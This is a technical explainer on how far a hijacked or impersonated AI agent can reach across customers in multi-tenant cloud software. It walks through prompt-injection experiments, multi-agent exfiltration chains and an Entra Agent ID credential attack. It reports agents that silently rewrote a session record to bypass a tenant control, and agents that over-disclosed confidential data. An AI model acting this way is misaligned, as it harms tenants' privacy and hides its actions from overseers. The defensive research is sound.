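# How far a compromised AI agent can reach across customers in shared, federated cloud software

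## What are tenants, federated services and an agent's blast radius?

Multi-tenant software as a service (SaaS) is software that a provider runs as one shared system for many customer organisations. Each customer is a tenant, and its data should be invisible to the other tenants. These systems now include AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, using credentials that a person or company has given them. Some credentials give access to one tenant's data, and others to the data of hundreds. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the extent of the damage an attacker could do by taking control of an agent or impersonating it. The blast radius depends on how many tenants' data the agent's credentials give access to and how well the shared system keeps the tenants apart.

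### How providers keep tenants apart

Suppose a thousand hotels subscribe to the same booking service, and one program handles all their rooms, prices and guests. When a receptionist at a Lisbon hotel signs in, she sees her hotel's reservations. The guest list of a rival hotel in Porto may be a few rows away in the same database table, and only the software keeps her from seeing it.

The tenant in this example is the hotel, not the receptionist or the guest. Microsoft's *Multitenant SaaS database tenancy patterns* calls customers tenants because they rent the software instead of buying a licence. A tenant can also be part of a company. Microsoft's *Tenancy models for a multitenant solution* allows for one customer to have several tenants, for instance when its divisions have different requirements.

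Providers usually separate tenants in one of three ways. The most thorough is to give each hotel its own copy of the application and its own database, with no interaction between copies. This is also the most expensive, since every database has to be large enough for its own busiest hour. Microsoft expects it to serve hundreds of tenants at most. A cheaper design runs one application for all the hotels but still gives each its own database. Microsoft also rates this design's isolation as high, and considers it workable for hundreds of thousands of tenants.

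The cheapest option, at least for small tenants, puts everyone's rows into shared tables and adds a column that identifies the tenant, here by the hotel's number. When the receptionist asks for tonight's arrivals, the application adds a condition to the database query that limits the results to her hotel's number. Spread over several databases, this design can hold millions of tenants, but Microsoft says it "necessarily sacrifices tenant isolation". If a developer forgets the condition in one query, that query returns every hotel's rows. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, a study of a working hotel system, point out that this mistake produces no error message, so it can go unnoticed. Some databases can apply the condition automatically, a feature called row-level security.

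A login does not solve this problem, because a faulty query can show the receptionist Porto's guests even if she has signed in properly and has only the rights her job requires. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains in *The isolation mindset* that authentication (checking who someone is) and authorization (checking what they may do) are only part of isolation. AWS also advises against leaving isolation to the developers of individual features, because sooner or later one of them will cross a tenant boundary by accident.

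Microsoft notes that even when every tenant has a standalone copy with its own database, the vendor can reach all the databases, and may want to for maintenance and for reports across customers. Separate databases therefore protect hotels from one another much better than they protect them from a person or agent with the vendor's access.

### Federation, consent and access tokens

Hotels use many cloud services, and those services increasingly accept identities that another organisation vouches for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines federation in its *Glossary* of digital identity as a process for conveying identity and authentication information across a set of networked systems.

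Single sign-on is the everyday form of federation. The receptionist signs in once with her employer's identity provider, the system that authenticates staff. When she opens the booking service, the identity provider sends it an assertion, a statement that she has signed in, perhaps with her name and role attached. The booking service checks the assertion and lets her in without handling her password. This works because the organisations have already agreed, in a trust agreement, on the terms for accepting each other's assertions. An attacker who can get the identity provider to issue false assertions can therefore enter every service that accepts them.

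Programs need access as well as people, and for them the common standard is OAuth. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, explains it with a customer who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth she would have to give the printing service her password. That would open far more than her photos, and she could withdraw it only by changing the password, which would lock out every other program that used it. With OAuth the exchange runs as follows:

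1. The printing service asks for access, and the customer signs in with an authorization server that the photo site trusts.
2. She approves the request. This step is consent.
3. The authorization server gives the printing service an access token, a string that stands for particular rights over a limited time.
4. The printing service presents the token with each request, and the photo site checks it before releasing anything.

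The server may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The most common kind of access token is the bearer token. A companion standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines it as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as any other holder. The standard's sample token lasts an hour and comes with a refresh token.

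OAuth also lets an application act on its own behalf, with no user present, which is how a single program can work inside many organisations. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, supports this. Microsoft cautions that an Entra tenant is a directory of an organisation's accounts and applications, not a customer of a SaaS product, though both meanings of "tenant" separate one organisation from another. The publisher of a multi-tenant application registers it once, in its own home tenant. Each customer that consents then gets a local entry for the application, called a service principal, which defines what the application may do in that customer's tenant.

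In Microsoft's example, a company called Adatum writes a human-resources application, and administrators at two other companies, Contoso and Fabrikam, approve it. Contoso and Fabrikam each have their own service principal for the application, with the permissions their administrator granted. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) adds that an outside application can act through a service principal in a customer's tenant without a user account, much as a service account does on an office network.

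Contoso's consent gives nobody any right to Fabrikam's data. But both companies use the same application, which has a single registration at Adatum, its publisher. Adatum can give that registration a secret or certificate that proves the application's identity. Although Contoso and Fabrikam consented separately, both now depend on how well Adatum protects that credential.

### Agents and tool calls

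A language model by itself produces only text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it tools and acts on what it writes. Suppose a hotel manager asks an agent which of tonight's guests have not paid. The program has given the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of the arguments it takes. The model writes a tool call, which might name a tool that looks up reservations and give tonight's date as an argument. The program runs the call with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the model's context window, which is the text the model works from. The model then produces either another call or an answer.

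The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this exchange, introduced in late 2024. It lets any model work with any data source without a connector built for that pair. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's security (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), describes three parts. The host is the application that the user sees, a client inside the host handles the messages, and a server exposes the tools and data. When the MCP project released a new version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

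That version dropped sessions, so each request is separate and a server cannot rely on what it established earlier in a conversation. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to implement access controls and validate tool inputs. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, so a company can let its agents run unattended.

Baig and colleagues stress that the model generates the arguments in a tool call. The user does not pick them directly, and they depend on everything in the context window, including documents and messages that the agent has just fetched. This matters for tenants because, if a tool takes a hotel's number as an argument, the model's output determines which hotel's data the agent requests.

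### Why one agent may cover many tenants

The Lisbon receptionist's agent needs access to one hotel, but many legitimate jobs require access to more than one tenant. A corporate group may own forty hotels, each a separate tenant, and want one agent to compare their occupancy. A managed service provider, a firm that runs computer systems for other businesses, holds administrative rights that its clients have delegated to it. A vendor's support desk has to open the account of whichever customer has a problem, so an agent that handles support tickets needs the same access. An assistant that a vendor builds into its product may serve all thousand hotels from one back end, with software limiting its access to the right hotel for each request.

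A credential's entitlement is the full set of tenants whose data it may lawfully reach. The working tenant is the one the agent's current task is for. The two are the same for the receptionist's agent, but the group's agent is entitled to reach forty hotels even while it answers a question about one. In the system that Baig and colleagues studied, most accounts covered few hotels and a small number of portfolio operators covered many more, so an average would hide the accounts that matter most.

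How serious a leak between tenants is also depends on who they are. When forty hotels have the same owner, data leaked from one to another may stay within the company. A managed service provider's clients may be strangers or competitors, so the same leak between them is a full breach.

### How an agent becomes compromised

A compromised agent is one that acts for an attacker. Attackers can compromise an agent by hijacking its instructions, stealing its credentials or breaching the platform it runs on, and each method requires largely different defences.

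Attackers hijack an agent through prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. A user can type the text directly, but the more common worry is indirect injection, where it arrives in something the agent fetches. A guest of the Lisbon hotel might write in the "special requests" field of a booking that the assistant must first export all guest lists and send them to a certain address. The model receives the manager's question and the guest's text through the same channel, and Baig and colleagues argue that it has no reliable way to tell an instruction from data. The attacker never touches the credentials, because the agent uses them on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority.

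A thief with the agent's credentials does not need the model. Anyone who copies a bearer token from a log file or a supplier's server can present it, and the service cannot detect from the token alone that the holder has changed. Protection against prompt injection does not prevent this. An access token that expires within an hour limits how long the thief can use it, unless the refresh token was also stolen.

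In a platform breach, the attacker gets into the software that hosts the agent or supplies its tools. Gaire and colleagues describe developers who publish an MCP server and alter its tools after customers have installed it, and they warn that one compromised server can affect all the agents and services that depend on it. Their survey of known techniques is evidence that these routes exist, but it doesn't measure how often attackers use them. A platform breach can have the widest reach because a platform may store credentials for every tenant it serves, which would let the attacker go beyond what one agent was allowed to see.

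### What the blast radius measures

The blast radius is everything an attacker could read, change or destroy through one compromise. It can be measured in tenants, records, or both. Baig and colleagues say that when a hijacked agent's tools take the tenant as an argument, the blast radius is everything the agent is authorized to access, however narrow its current task.

What an agent is allowed to reach, what it can reach and what an attacker took are different things, though discussions of breaches often confuse them. Suppose someone hijacks the hotel group's agent while it is working on a single hotel. The agent is entitled to the data of forty hotels. It may be able to reach less than that, if its tools return only the data of the hotel that the manager selected before the task began. It may also be able to reach more. If one of the tools doesn't filter by hotel number, the agent can read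 the data of all thousand hotels in the service, although nobody granted it that right. Agents may also acquire rights beyond those they were meant to have. This is called privilege escalation, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies listed it among the risks of agentic AI. The attacker may have copied the guest lists of only three hotels before an administrator cancelled the agent's access.

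The blast radius in this case is forty, one or a thousand hotels, depending on how the software behaves. The loss, three hotels, also depends on what the attacker wanted and how much time there was. A breach notice that names three hotels therefore gives only a minimum for the blast radius, and a list of permissions gives the right figure only if the software enforces those permissions.

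## How can a hijacked agent reach another tenant's data without breaking a rule?

An attacker who hijacks the hotel group's agent while it is working on one hotel can read the other thirty-nine hotels' data without breaking into anything, because the agent's credential already covers them. Such an agent is called a confused deputy, a term that is older than language models and comes from a case in which a compiler destroyed a company's billing records.

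### The confused deputy

In the 1970s a company called Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form that a computer can execute. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, describes how a customer used the compiler to overwrite a file they had no right to change.

Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging information. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, then let it replace the bills with debugging text.

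Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer had lent the compiler the right to write to the customer's own files, and Tymshare had given it the right to write to the system directory. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it could not specify which right it was using when it opened a file. The operating system therefore accepted either.

The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler couldn't reject file names in other directories, since customers had good reasons to use them. A list of forbidden files would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive one. Tymshare's engineers added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

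Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so couldn't direct the compiler to write to it.

### Why a language model is a harder case

The compiler at least behaved predictably. Its engineers could work out which file it would open for any given input. Baig and colleagues argue that a language model with tools is a worse kind of deputy, which they call a stochastic deputy. Their definition has three conditions, and a deputy must meet all of them:

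1. **Delegated authority.** It holds rights over more than the current request needs, and it selects which of them to use.
2. **Non-deterministic selection.** The same input may lead to different selections, and nothing guarantees that a selection is correct.
3. **Channel confusion.** Instructions and data arrive through the same channel, so anyone who can place text where the deputy will read it can compete with the instructions of the person it works for.

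Teaching the agent to check whose authority it is using does not solve the confused-deputy problem, because the agent reads instructions and data through the same channel, and an attacker's text can interfere with the check. Passing tests is not enough either, because the agent may choose differently when given the same input. A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about three in a thousand, which could mean several failures a day for an agent that makes thousands of calls.

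Capabilities help only if the agent receives a single one, for the hotel its task involves. If the software around the agent gives it forty capabilities, one for each hotel, injected text can lead the model to use the wrong one.

### A check that passes

The choice is usually a number. Suppose the group's hotels are numbered 1 to 40, and the agent has a tool that takes a hotel's number and returns that hotel's reservations. A manager asks which guests at hotel 12 have not paid.

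1. The model writes a tool call with the number 12, and the server returns hotel 12's reservations. An attacker has made one of these bookings, with a note telling the assistant to fetch the reservations of hotel 31 as well.
2. The note is now in the context window alongside the manager's question. The model follows it and writes another call, this time with the number 31.
3. The server verifies the agent's access token and looks up its entitlement. Hotel 31 is in it, so the check passes.
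4. The database query filters correctly for hotel 31 and returns the names of hotel 31's guests.
5. The result enters the context window. From there the model can include it in an answer or pass it to another tool, such as one that sends email.

Every component worked as designed. The server correctly confirmed that this account may see hotel 31, but no component checked whether the manager's task had anything to do with that hotel.

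Baig and colleagues call this pattern parameter-mediated authorization and say it is overwhelmingly common. It is safe enough in ordinary software, because when a manager clicks a hotel on a web page, the program's code determines which number goes to the server. An attacker would have to change the code or steal the manager's credential to send a different one. When an agent makes the request, a guest's note can be enough to change the number.

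The paper expresses the consequence as a formula. Let $p$ be the account the agent acts for, $\mathcal{E}(p)$ its entitlement, and $\text{Rows}(t)$ the rows that belong to tenant $t$. Then an attacker who controls the agent can reach

$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

which is the union of the rows of every tenant in the entitlement. The working tenant does not appear in the formula.

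The server's check still stops the agent from reading a forty-first hotel that belongs to somebody else, and a receptionist's agent needs no more than that. The danger is mainly in accounts with broad access, where an attacker can choose the easiest way in. A guest can book the cheapest room in the group, plant the note there, and use it to target the most expensive hotel.

### The 373-trial experiment

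The formula assumes the attacker completely controls the agent. Baig and colleagues chose this assumption so that their argument doesn't depend on how well a model resists attack. They also ran 373 trials to see how real models behave. Three of the paper's four authors work for Fandaqah, the Saudi company that operates the hotel system they studied, so they were testing their preferred remedy on their own company's system.

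In each trial an agent received a hotel task and a set of tools. Its credential covered three hotels, and its task concerned one. The experiment compared three arrangements:

- The tool takes a hotel number, and the server serves any hotel in the entitlement.
- The tool and server are the same, but the prompt contains a standing rule never to retrieve another hotel's data, whoever asks.
- The tool takes no hotel number, and the server gets the hotel from a record of the session.

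The researchers used four kinds of request. One was an ordinary task, used as a control in only three trials. Another was a business pretext, in which the user claims to be preparing a comparison and asks for the same figures for a second hotel. The other two were blatant injections, one a fake order made to look like a privileged system message and the other an instruction inside a guest's note that the tool returned. A trial counted as a leak if any tool result contained a row from a hotel other than the one in the task. The researchers checked the server's log for this rather than relying on the agent's account of what it had done.

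They tested eight model configurations. Six ran on commercial models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three tiers of GPT-5.6. The others were two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. With a hotel number in the tool and no rule in the prompt, the number of trials that leaked was as follows:

| Model | Business pretext | Fake system order | Text in a guest's note |
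|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 (three tiers) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| All | 26 of 41 | 37 of 66 | 9 of 66 |

Under the business pretext, 26 agents asked for the second hotel's data, and the server supplied it every time. The other 15 agents, all running GPT-5.6, declined to ask. The leak rate was therefore 63% (95% confidence interval 48% to 76%), but that figure mostly reflects how many trials each model received, because GPT-5.6 never leaked the data and every other model always did.

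The 26 out of 26 result is nearly true by definition, because a server that accepts any hotel in the entitlement will accept a second one. Whether these cases are breaches is also debatable, since the account was entitled to all three hotels and comparing hotels is a normal part of running a group. Baig and colleagues chose the pretext because an honest manager and an attacker could send the same request, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording would find none. Some agents questioned whether the request was authorized but went ahead anyway. One asked the user to confirm that they had clearance and included the second hotel's figures in the same answer.

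The blatant injections leaked data in 46 of 132 trials, or 35%. Results varied widely between models, and a model that resisted one kind of attack could still fall for another. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed the fake system order every time but always ignored the guest's note. Claude Opus 5 refused all 26 blatant injections, and its agents quoted the note back and recommended finding out how it had got into the record. Yet in all 18 pretext trials, it went outside its task and fetched the second hotel's data when asked politely.

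These results also change quickly. If a hotel group had switched from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.6, failures on the fake system order would have dropped from 18 in 18 to 0 in 15, with no change to the group's own code. A later update could increase failures again.

### Telling the agent not to

The rule in the prompt looks very effective at first. None of the 33 pretext trials leaked data with the rule in place, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the true leak rate is about 10%.

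But 15 of those trials used GPT-5.6, which had declined the same request without the rule. The evidence that the rule has an effect therefore comes from the 18 Claude trials, where leaks fell from 18 to none. For those trials alone, the same statistical method gives an upper bound of about 18% on the leak rate. Baig and colleagues did not test the rule on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the commercial models that had followed injected text. The rule also has a basic weakness because it is just more text in the context window, with no special protection from an attacker's text.

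The experiment used fixed requests, but a real attacker can also keep trying. The benchmark *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests agents against a simulated user that tries to get them to do something their policy forbids, adapting its persuasion to their replies and continuing after they refuse. An agent that refuses one request for a second hotel may still comply during a long conversation, so the figure of 0 in 33 probably makes the agent look more resistant than it is.

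### Taking the number away

When the tool doesn't take a hotel number, the model can't use it to request another hotel. At least 24 agents tried to reach a second hotel in the 56 pretext trials, but no such call succeeded through the tool. This result doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, because the server has no way to accept such a request.

Twelve of the 56 trials still leaked data. The test set-up stored the record of which hotel a session covered where some agents could write to it, and twelve agents made it name a different hotel. Eleven ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one on GPT-5.4 mini. None mentioned the change in their answers to the user. Several Claude agents considered the same step and decided against it, one because it would be "circumventing the control rather than working within it".

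Baig and colleagues first suspected that leaks depended on whether the agent had access to a general-purpose computer as well as the hotel tools. They ran Claude 15 times with that access and 15 times without it, and found no leaks either way. An agent needs the access to alter the record, but whether it does so seems to depend on the model. The company's live system keeps the hotel list in a cryptographically signed token, and its server rejected every altered token the researchers sent. The live design should therefore close this gap, though it slows the database, an effect the paper measures separately.

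Those twelve agents worked around a tool's limits to give a user a comparison, and no attacker was involved. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports related failures from a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The exercise gave three agents 12 routine office, customer-service and personal tasks, with simulated users and no attacker. None of the agents was both fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Agents often finished a task successfully but read records they didn't need or sent information to the wrong person. So some agents will cross an unenforced boundary even when nobody is trying to make them, which makes an attacker's job easier.

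The exact percentages in the hotel experiment won't carry over to other companies, because they come from one system, most of the cells hold fewer than twenty trials, and the two small models had only four trials each. But the mechanism should carry over, since any server that accepts a tenant's number from a model and checks it only against the entitlement will return the data of any tenant in that entitlement when the model supplies that tenant's number.

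### When one agent asks another

So far the hijacked agent has held the necessary rights itself. It can also borrow them by asking another agent.

Imagine that a travel agency's agent books rooms by sending messages to a hotel group's agent. An attacker hijacks the travel agency's agent with a prompt injection and has it ask for tomorrow's arrivals at all forty of the group's hotels, supposedly to coordinate airport transfers. The hotel group's agent looks them up with its own access token, and the booking service allows all forty requests because that agent's account is entitled to make them. The hotel group's agent then sends the arrivals to the hijacked agent, even though the travel agency has no access to any guest list.

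A hijacked agent without permission for some action can ask an agent that has it, and the receiving agent treats the request as legitimate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a confused deputy failure that arises from the way agents delegate work, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department. They argue that language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. They recommend that a request from another agent never count as proof of authorization, and that the receiving agent check each privileged action against what its own organization currently allows.

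Reid and colleagues talked to a selection of companies in mid-2026 and concluded that firms still rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. However, customers' own agents have begun to use companies' services, and a company may not know that it is dealing with one. Attackers are also already writing text for agents to read. The framework cites a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that counted 506 attempted injections in 72 hours, though this figure doesn't show how many worked.

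Most research on prompt injection is of limited help here. *ConVerse* (2025), a benchmark for conversations between agents, notes that the well-known test suite AgentDojo involves a single agent and a single turn. Attacks that pass through several agents need separate experiments.

### OMNI-LEAK

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small office system to measure such a chain. A user talks to an orchestrator, an agent that divides a request into parts and passes them to specialised agents. One turns questions into database queries, and another sends email. The database has a public table of employees and their departments, and a private table with their social security numbers.

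The system has proper access control. When a user lacks the necessary privileges, the database agent can't read the private table or even detect that it exists, so an attacker without them can't get the data by asking the agent, however the request is worded.

The attacker therefore waits for someone else to ask:

1. The attacker places an instruction in the public table.
2. A user with access to the private table asks a harmless question, such as which department an employee works in.
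3. The database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer. If it follows the instruction, it fetches the social security numbers, using the privileged user's rights.
4. Its reply to the orchestrator contains the numbers and a request to email them to a certain address.
5. The orchestrator passes the request on, and the email agent sends the message.

Access control worked throughout. Only a privileged user's session read the private table, and the email agent had no access to the database.

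Naik and colleagues wrote two versions of each of ten attacks, one for an attacker who knows how the database is organised and one for an attacker who doesn't. They tested every version with five harmless questions and three sizes of database, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs on each of five models. They counted an attack as successful only if the right numbers reached the attacker's address.

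When the attacker knew nothing about the database, GPT-4.1 mini leaked about once in every 7 questions on the two smaller databases. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked once in 14 to 20 questions, and GPT-4.1 once in 34 to 56. The model o4-mini leaked only when the attacker knew the database's structure, and then only about once in 500 questions on the smallest database. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked. A larger database didn't make the attack consistently harder, but each success exposed more numbers, because one email carried the whole list of 5, 20 or 100.

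Even a low leak rate can expose data when many people use a system. Naik and colleagues calculate that one leak in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that each person asks one question a day, that everyone who asks has access to the private data, and that every question leads the agent to the planted text. The experiment met the last condition by design, because all five test questions were about departments, where the attack was placed. In a real company, most questions wouldn't touch the poisoned record, so a leak would take longer. But the rates are averages over all ten attacks, and an attacker would use the most effective one, which would leak data more often.

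Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score depended on the set-up. In a variant with no email agent, attackers tried to get the private data copied into the public table. Those who knew the database's structure succeeded about once in 9 to 12 questions, using nearly the same wording as before. Naik and colleagues guess that the model's safety training covered suspicious email addresses.

In tests that mixed models, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents below it, the attack succeeded once in 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had paraphrased the attacker's instruction, so the orchestrator received what looked like a normal request from another agent. With the models swapped, the attack always failed in four of six conditions and succeeded at most once in 84 questions in the other two. The agent that reads the attacker's text seems to matter most, and a more resistant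 model further up the chain may never receive anything suspicious.

In the Australian framework, Reid and colleagues suggest a layer that rephrases messages between agents, because this can break up an injected instruction before it spreads. In the mixed test, however, rephrasing disguised the instruction. A neutral layer that rephrases every message might do better than a hijacked agent rephrasing its own messages, but the result is a reason to test such a layer before trusting it.

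All the agents in OMNI-LEAK belong to one organisation, and the boundary that fails is between ordinary and privileged staff, not between tenants. The same steps would work between tenants if the planted text were in one tenant's records and the person asking had rights to several, but this wasn't tested. The models are from 2025 and older than most of those in the hotel experiment, so the success rates are probably out of date.

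### Agents that work for different organisations

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, as agents working for different parties. Each agent ran on its own isolated machine with private documents, tools and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers, led by a team at Salesforce, recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, ranging from handling customer records to negotiating contracts. They didn't hijack any agents, so the study shows how agents normally treat one another's messages.

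No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents noticed contradictions but did not act on them. Agents checked claims only where the surrounding system forced them to. The researchers conclude that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member, which is consistent with OMNI-LEAK's results when it mixed strong and weak models.

The agents also disclosed too much. They tended to paste whole files into messages when a single fact would have been enough, and buyers' agents routinely revealed their private spending rules to sellers. In one scenario, two agents settled a dispute over a service failure for $24,000. The settlement passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential findings about the cause of the failure, and its conduct scored 4 out of 10.

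Shekkizhar and colleagues say they identified kinds of failure and didn't estimate how often each occurs. Still, both behaviors would help a hijacked travel agency agent, because the hotel group's agent would be unlikely to verify the story about airport transfers and might well send complete booking records when asked only for arrival times.

Data can also leak without a message between agents if a vendor's assistant handles requests from two hotels in the same context window, even when it fetched each hotel's data with the correct rights. Reid and colleagues warn that models can't reliably track which information belongs to whom, since developers mostly train them to talk to one user at a time. They cite research by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings between several parties, despite explicit instructions to protect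 it. The server's tenant check can't prevent this kind of leak, because it happens after the server has released the data.

Leaks between organisations are also harder to undo than leaks within one. If the hotel group's agent sends its guest lists to another agent inside the group, the group can delete the copies. Once the lists are with the travel agency, the group has to ask the agency to delete them, or rely on a contract or a court. The group may not learn what happened, because its logs show its agent answering a business partner, while the injected text is in the travel agency's logs. Neither company can see the whole attack unless they have arranged to combine their records.

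## How can one stolen agent identity open many tenants at once?

An attacker who steals an agent's credential may be able to enter many tenants at once without hijacking the agent's model. An identity service such as Microsoft's Entra ID issues access tokens to anyone who can authenticate with an application's credential. If the application is multi-tenant, the same credential works in every tenant that has approved the application, even if the agent isn't running.

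### One secret, many consents

Suppose a software company sells a pricing agent to 300 hotel groups, each with its own Entra tenant. Like Adatum's human-resources application, the agent has one registration and one secret, both in the software company's home tenant, and a service principal in the tenant of each group that has consented.

When the agent works for one group, the company's server sends Entra the secret and the identifier of that group's tenant, and Entra returns an access token for that tenant. For the next group, the server sends the same secret with a different tenant's identifier. A thief who copies the secret can do the same for all 300 groups. Each token carries only the permissions that group granted, so the thief might get full guest records from one group and only room prices from another.

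All 300 hotel groups depend on how well the company protects the secret, but an attacker who takes over one group's tenant gains nothing in the other 299, because the secret isn't stored in that tenant. A stolen secret's reach is also limited because, according to Microsoft, a multi-tenant application registered in its commercial cloud doesn't work in its US government cloud.

A vendor can also reach many tenants by storing a separate token for each. If the 300 hotel groups each connect the agent to their sales records, the vendor may hold 300 tokens in one database. A thief who copies the database can enter as many tenants as one who steals an application's secret, but each copied token opens only the tenant it came from and stops working when it expires or someone revokes it. A thief with the application's secret can keep getting new tokens until someone removes the secret, including tokens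 for a hotel group that consents next month.

### Midnight Blizzard

Attackers exploited trust between tenants before companies had many agents. In late November 2023, a group broke into an old Microsoft test tenant and from there got into the company's email. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and UK governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the group Midnight Blizzard got from a test tenant into Microsoft's corporate environment. The group guessed the password of a test account that had no second sign-in factor. It tried only a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, and sent the attempts through home internet connections so that they looked like ordinary traffic. In the test tenant it found an old application with elevated access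 to the corporate environment. It then created more applications and used the old one to give them access to corporate mailboxes.

Microsoft (2024) said the attackers had reached a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts, though these included accounts belonging to senior leaders and members of the security and legal teams. At first the attackers seemed to be looking for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began.

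The test tenant wasn't used for production, so the application was probably the most valuable thing in it. Both tenants belonged to Microsoft, which found no evidence that the attackers had entered the systems it hosts for customers. But the stolen email contained secrets, some of which customers had sent to Microsoft. In March 2024 Microsoft reported that the attackers were trying to use these secrets and had used information from the email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems.

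### How Microsoft gives agents an identity

Entra Agent ID extends Microsoft's application model to AI agents. Microsoft already uses it widely in its own products, including Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. According to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft began automatically moving older Copilot Studio agents to Entra Agent ID in September 2026.

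The system has four kinds of object:

- A blueprint is the publisher's registration for a type of agent. It holds the credentials for every agent that comes from it.
- A blueprint principal is the blueprint's local entry in a tenant that has added it. It can create agents in that tenant.
- An agent identity is the account of one agent in one tenant, with its own permissions.
- An agent user is an optional user account for an agent that needs something only users can have, such as a mailbox.

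The pricing company would own one blueprint. Each of the 300 hotel groups would have a blueprint principal and an agent identity for each of its agents.

Microsoft says an agent identity has no credentials of its own and can receive tokens only in the tenant where it was created. When an agent needs to act, the software behind it uses the blueprint's credential to get a first token, which names the agent. It then exchanges that token for a second one, which carries the agent's permissions. Anyone with the blueprint's credential can do the same for any agent created from that blueprint.

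This makes the risk from a single agent easy to misjudge. An administrator at one hotel group who looks up the pricing agent will correctly find that its account works only in that tenant. But the blueprint above it may be multi-tenant, with a credential that can obtain tokens for the agents of all 300 groups. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), which tested the sign-in process with a modified authentication tool, also warns that compromising a blueprint's credentials may affect all the agent identities under it.

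### From one tenant to full control of another

In June 2026, Datadog Security Labs, the research team at a company that sells security monitoring, demonstrated what an attacker could do with a blueprint. Its three-part series, *Entra Agent ID* (2026), describes the attack, which the team staged with two tenants, one for a parent company and one for its subsidiary.

The parent had published a blueprint called People Team Agents, for tools that help the staff who look after employees. The subsidiary had added the blueprint to its own tenant and used it to create an agent that helps employees who can't sign in. The attacker began with a stolen account in the parent's tenant. The account's role allowed it to administer agents there, which is a serious foothold but gives no direct rights in the subsidiary. The attack then went as follows:

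1. The attacker added a new credential to the People Team Agents blueprint, which the stolen account was allowed to do.
2. The blueprint turned out to have no agents in the parent's tenant. A guest account in the parent's directory led the attacker to the subsidiary.
3. The subsidiary's administrator had consented to the blueprint, so Entra accepted the new credential there as well.
4. The attacker used the credential to obtain a token as the subsidiary's agent.
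5. The agent had permission to issue temporary access passes. The attacker issued one for an account with the Global Administrator role, signed in with it, and had full control of the subsidiary's tenant.

A temporary access pass is a short code that lets someone, such as an employee who has lost a phone, sign in to an account without a password or second factor. The subsidiary's agent needed to issue passes to do its job, but its permission covered every account in the tenant, including administrators' accounts. If the agent had only been able to read employees' names, the same theft would have given the attacker only those names.

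Microsoft does not allow agents to hold the Global Administrator role. But an agent with permission to issue passes could give an attacker the same powers in one more step, by letting them into the account of someone who held the role. Datadog Security Labs reported in July 2026 that administrators could still give agents permissions of this kind.

None of the steps involved a language model. The attacker never sent the agent a message, so even complete resistance to prompt injection would not have made the agent harder to impersonate.

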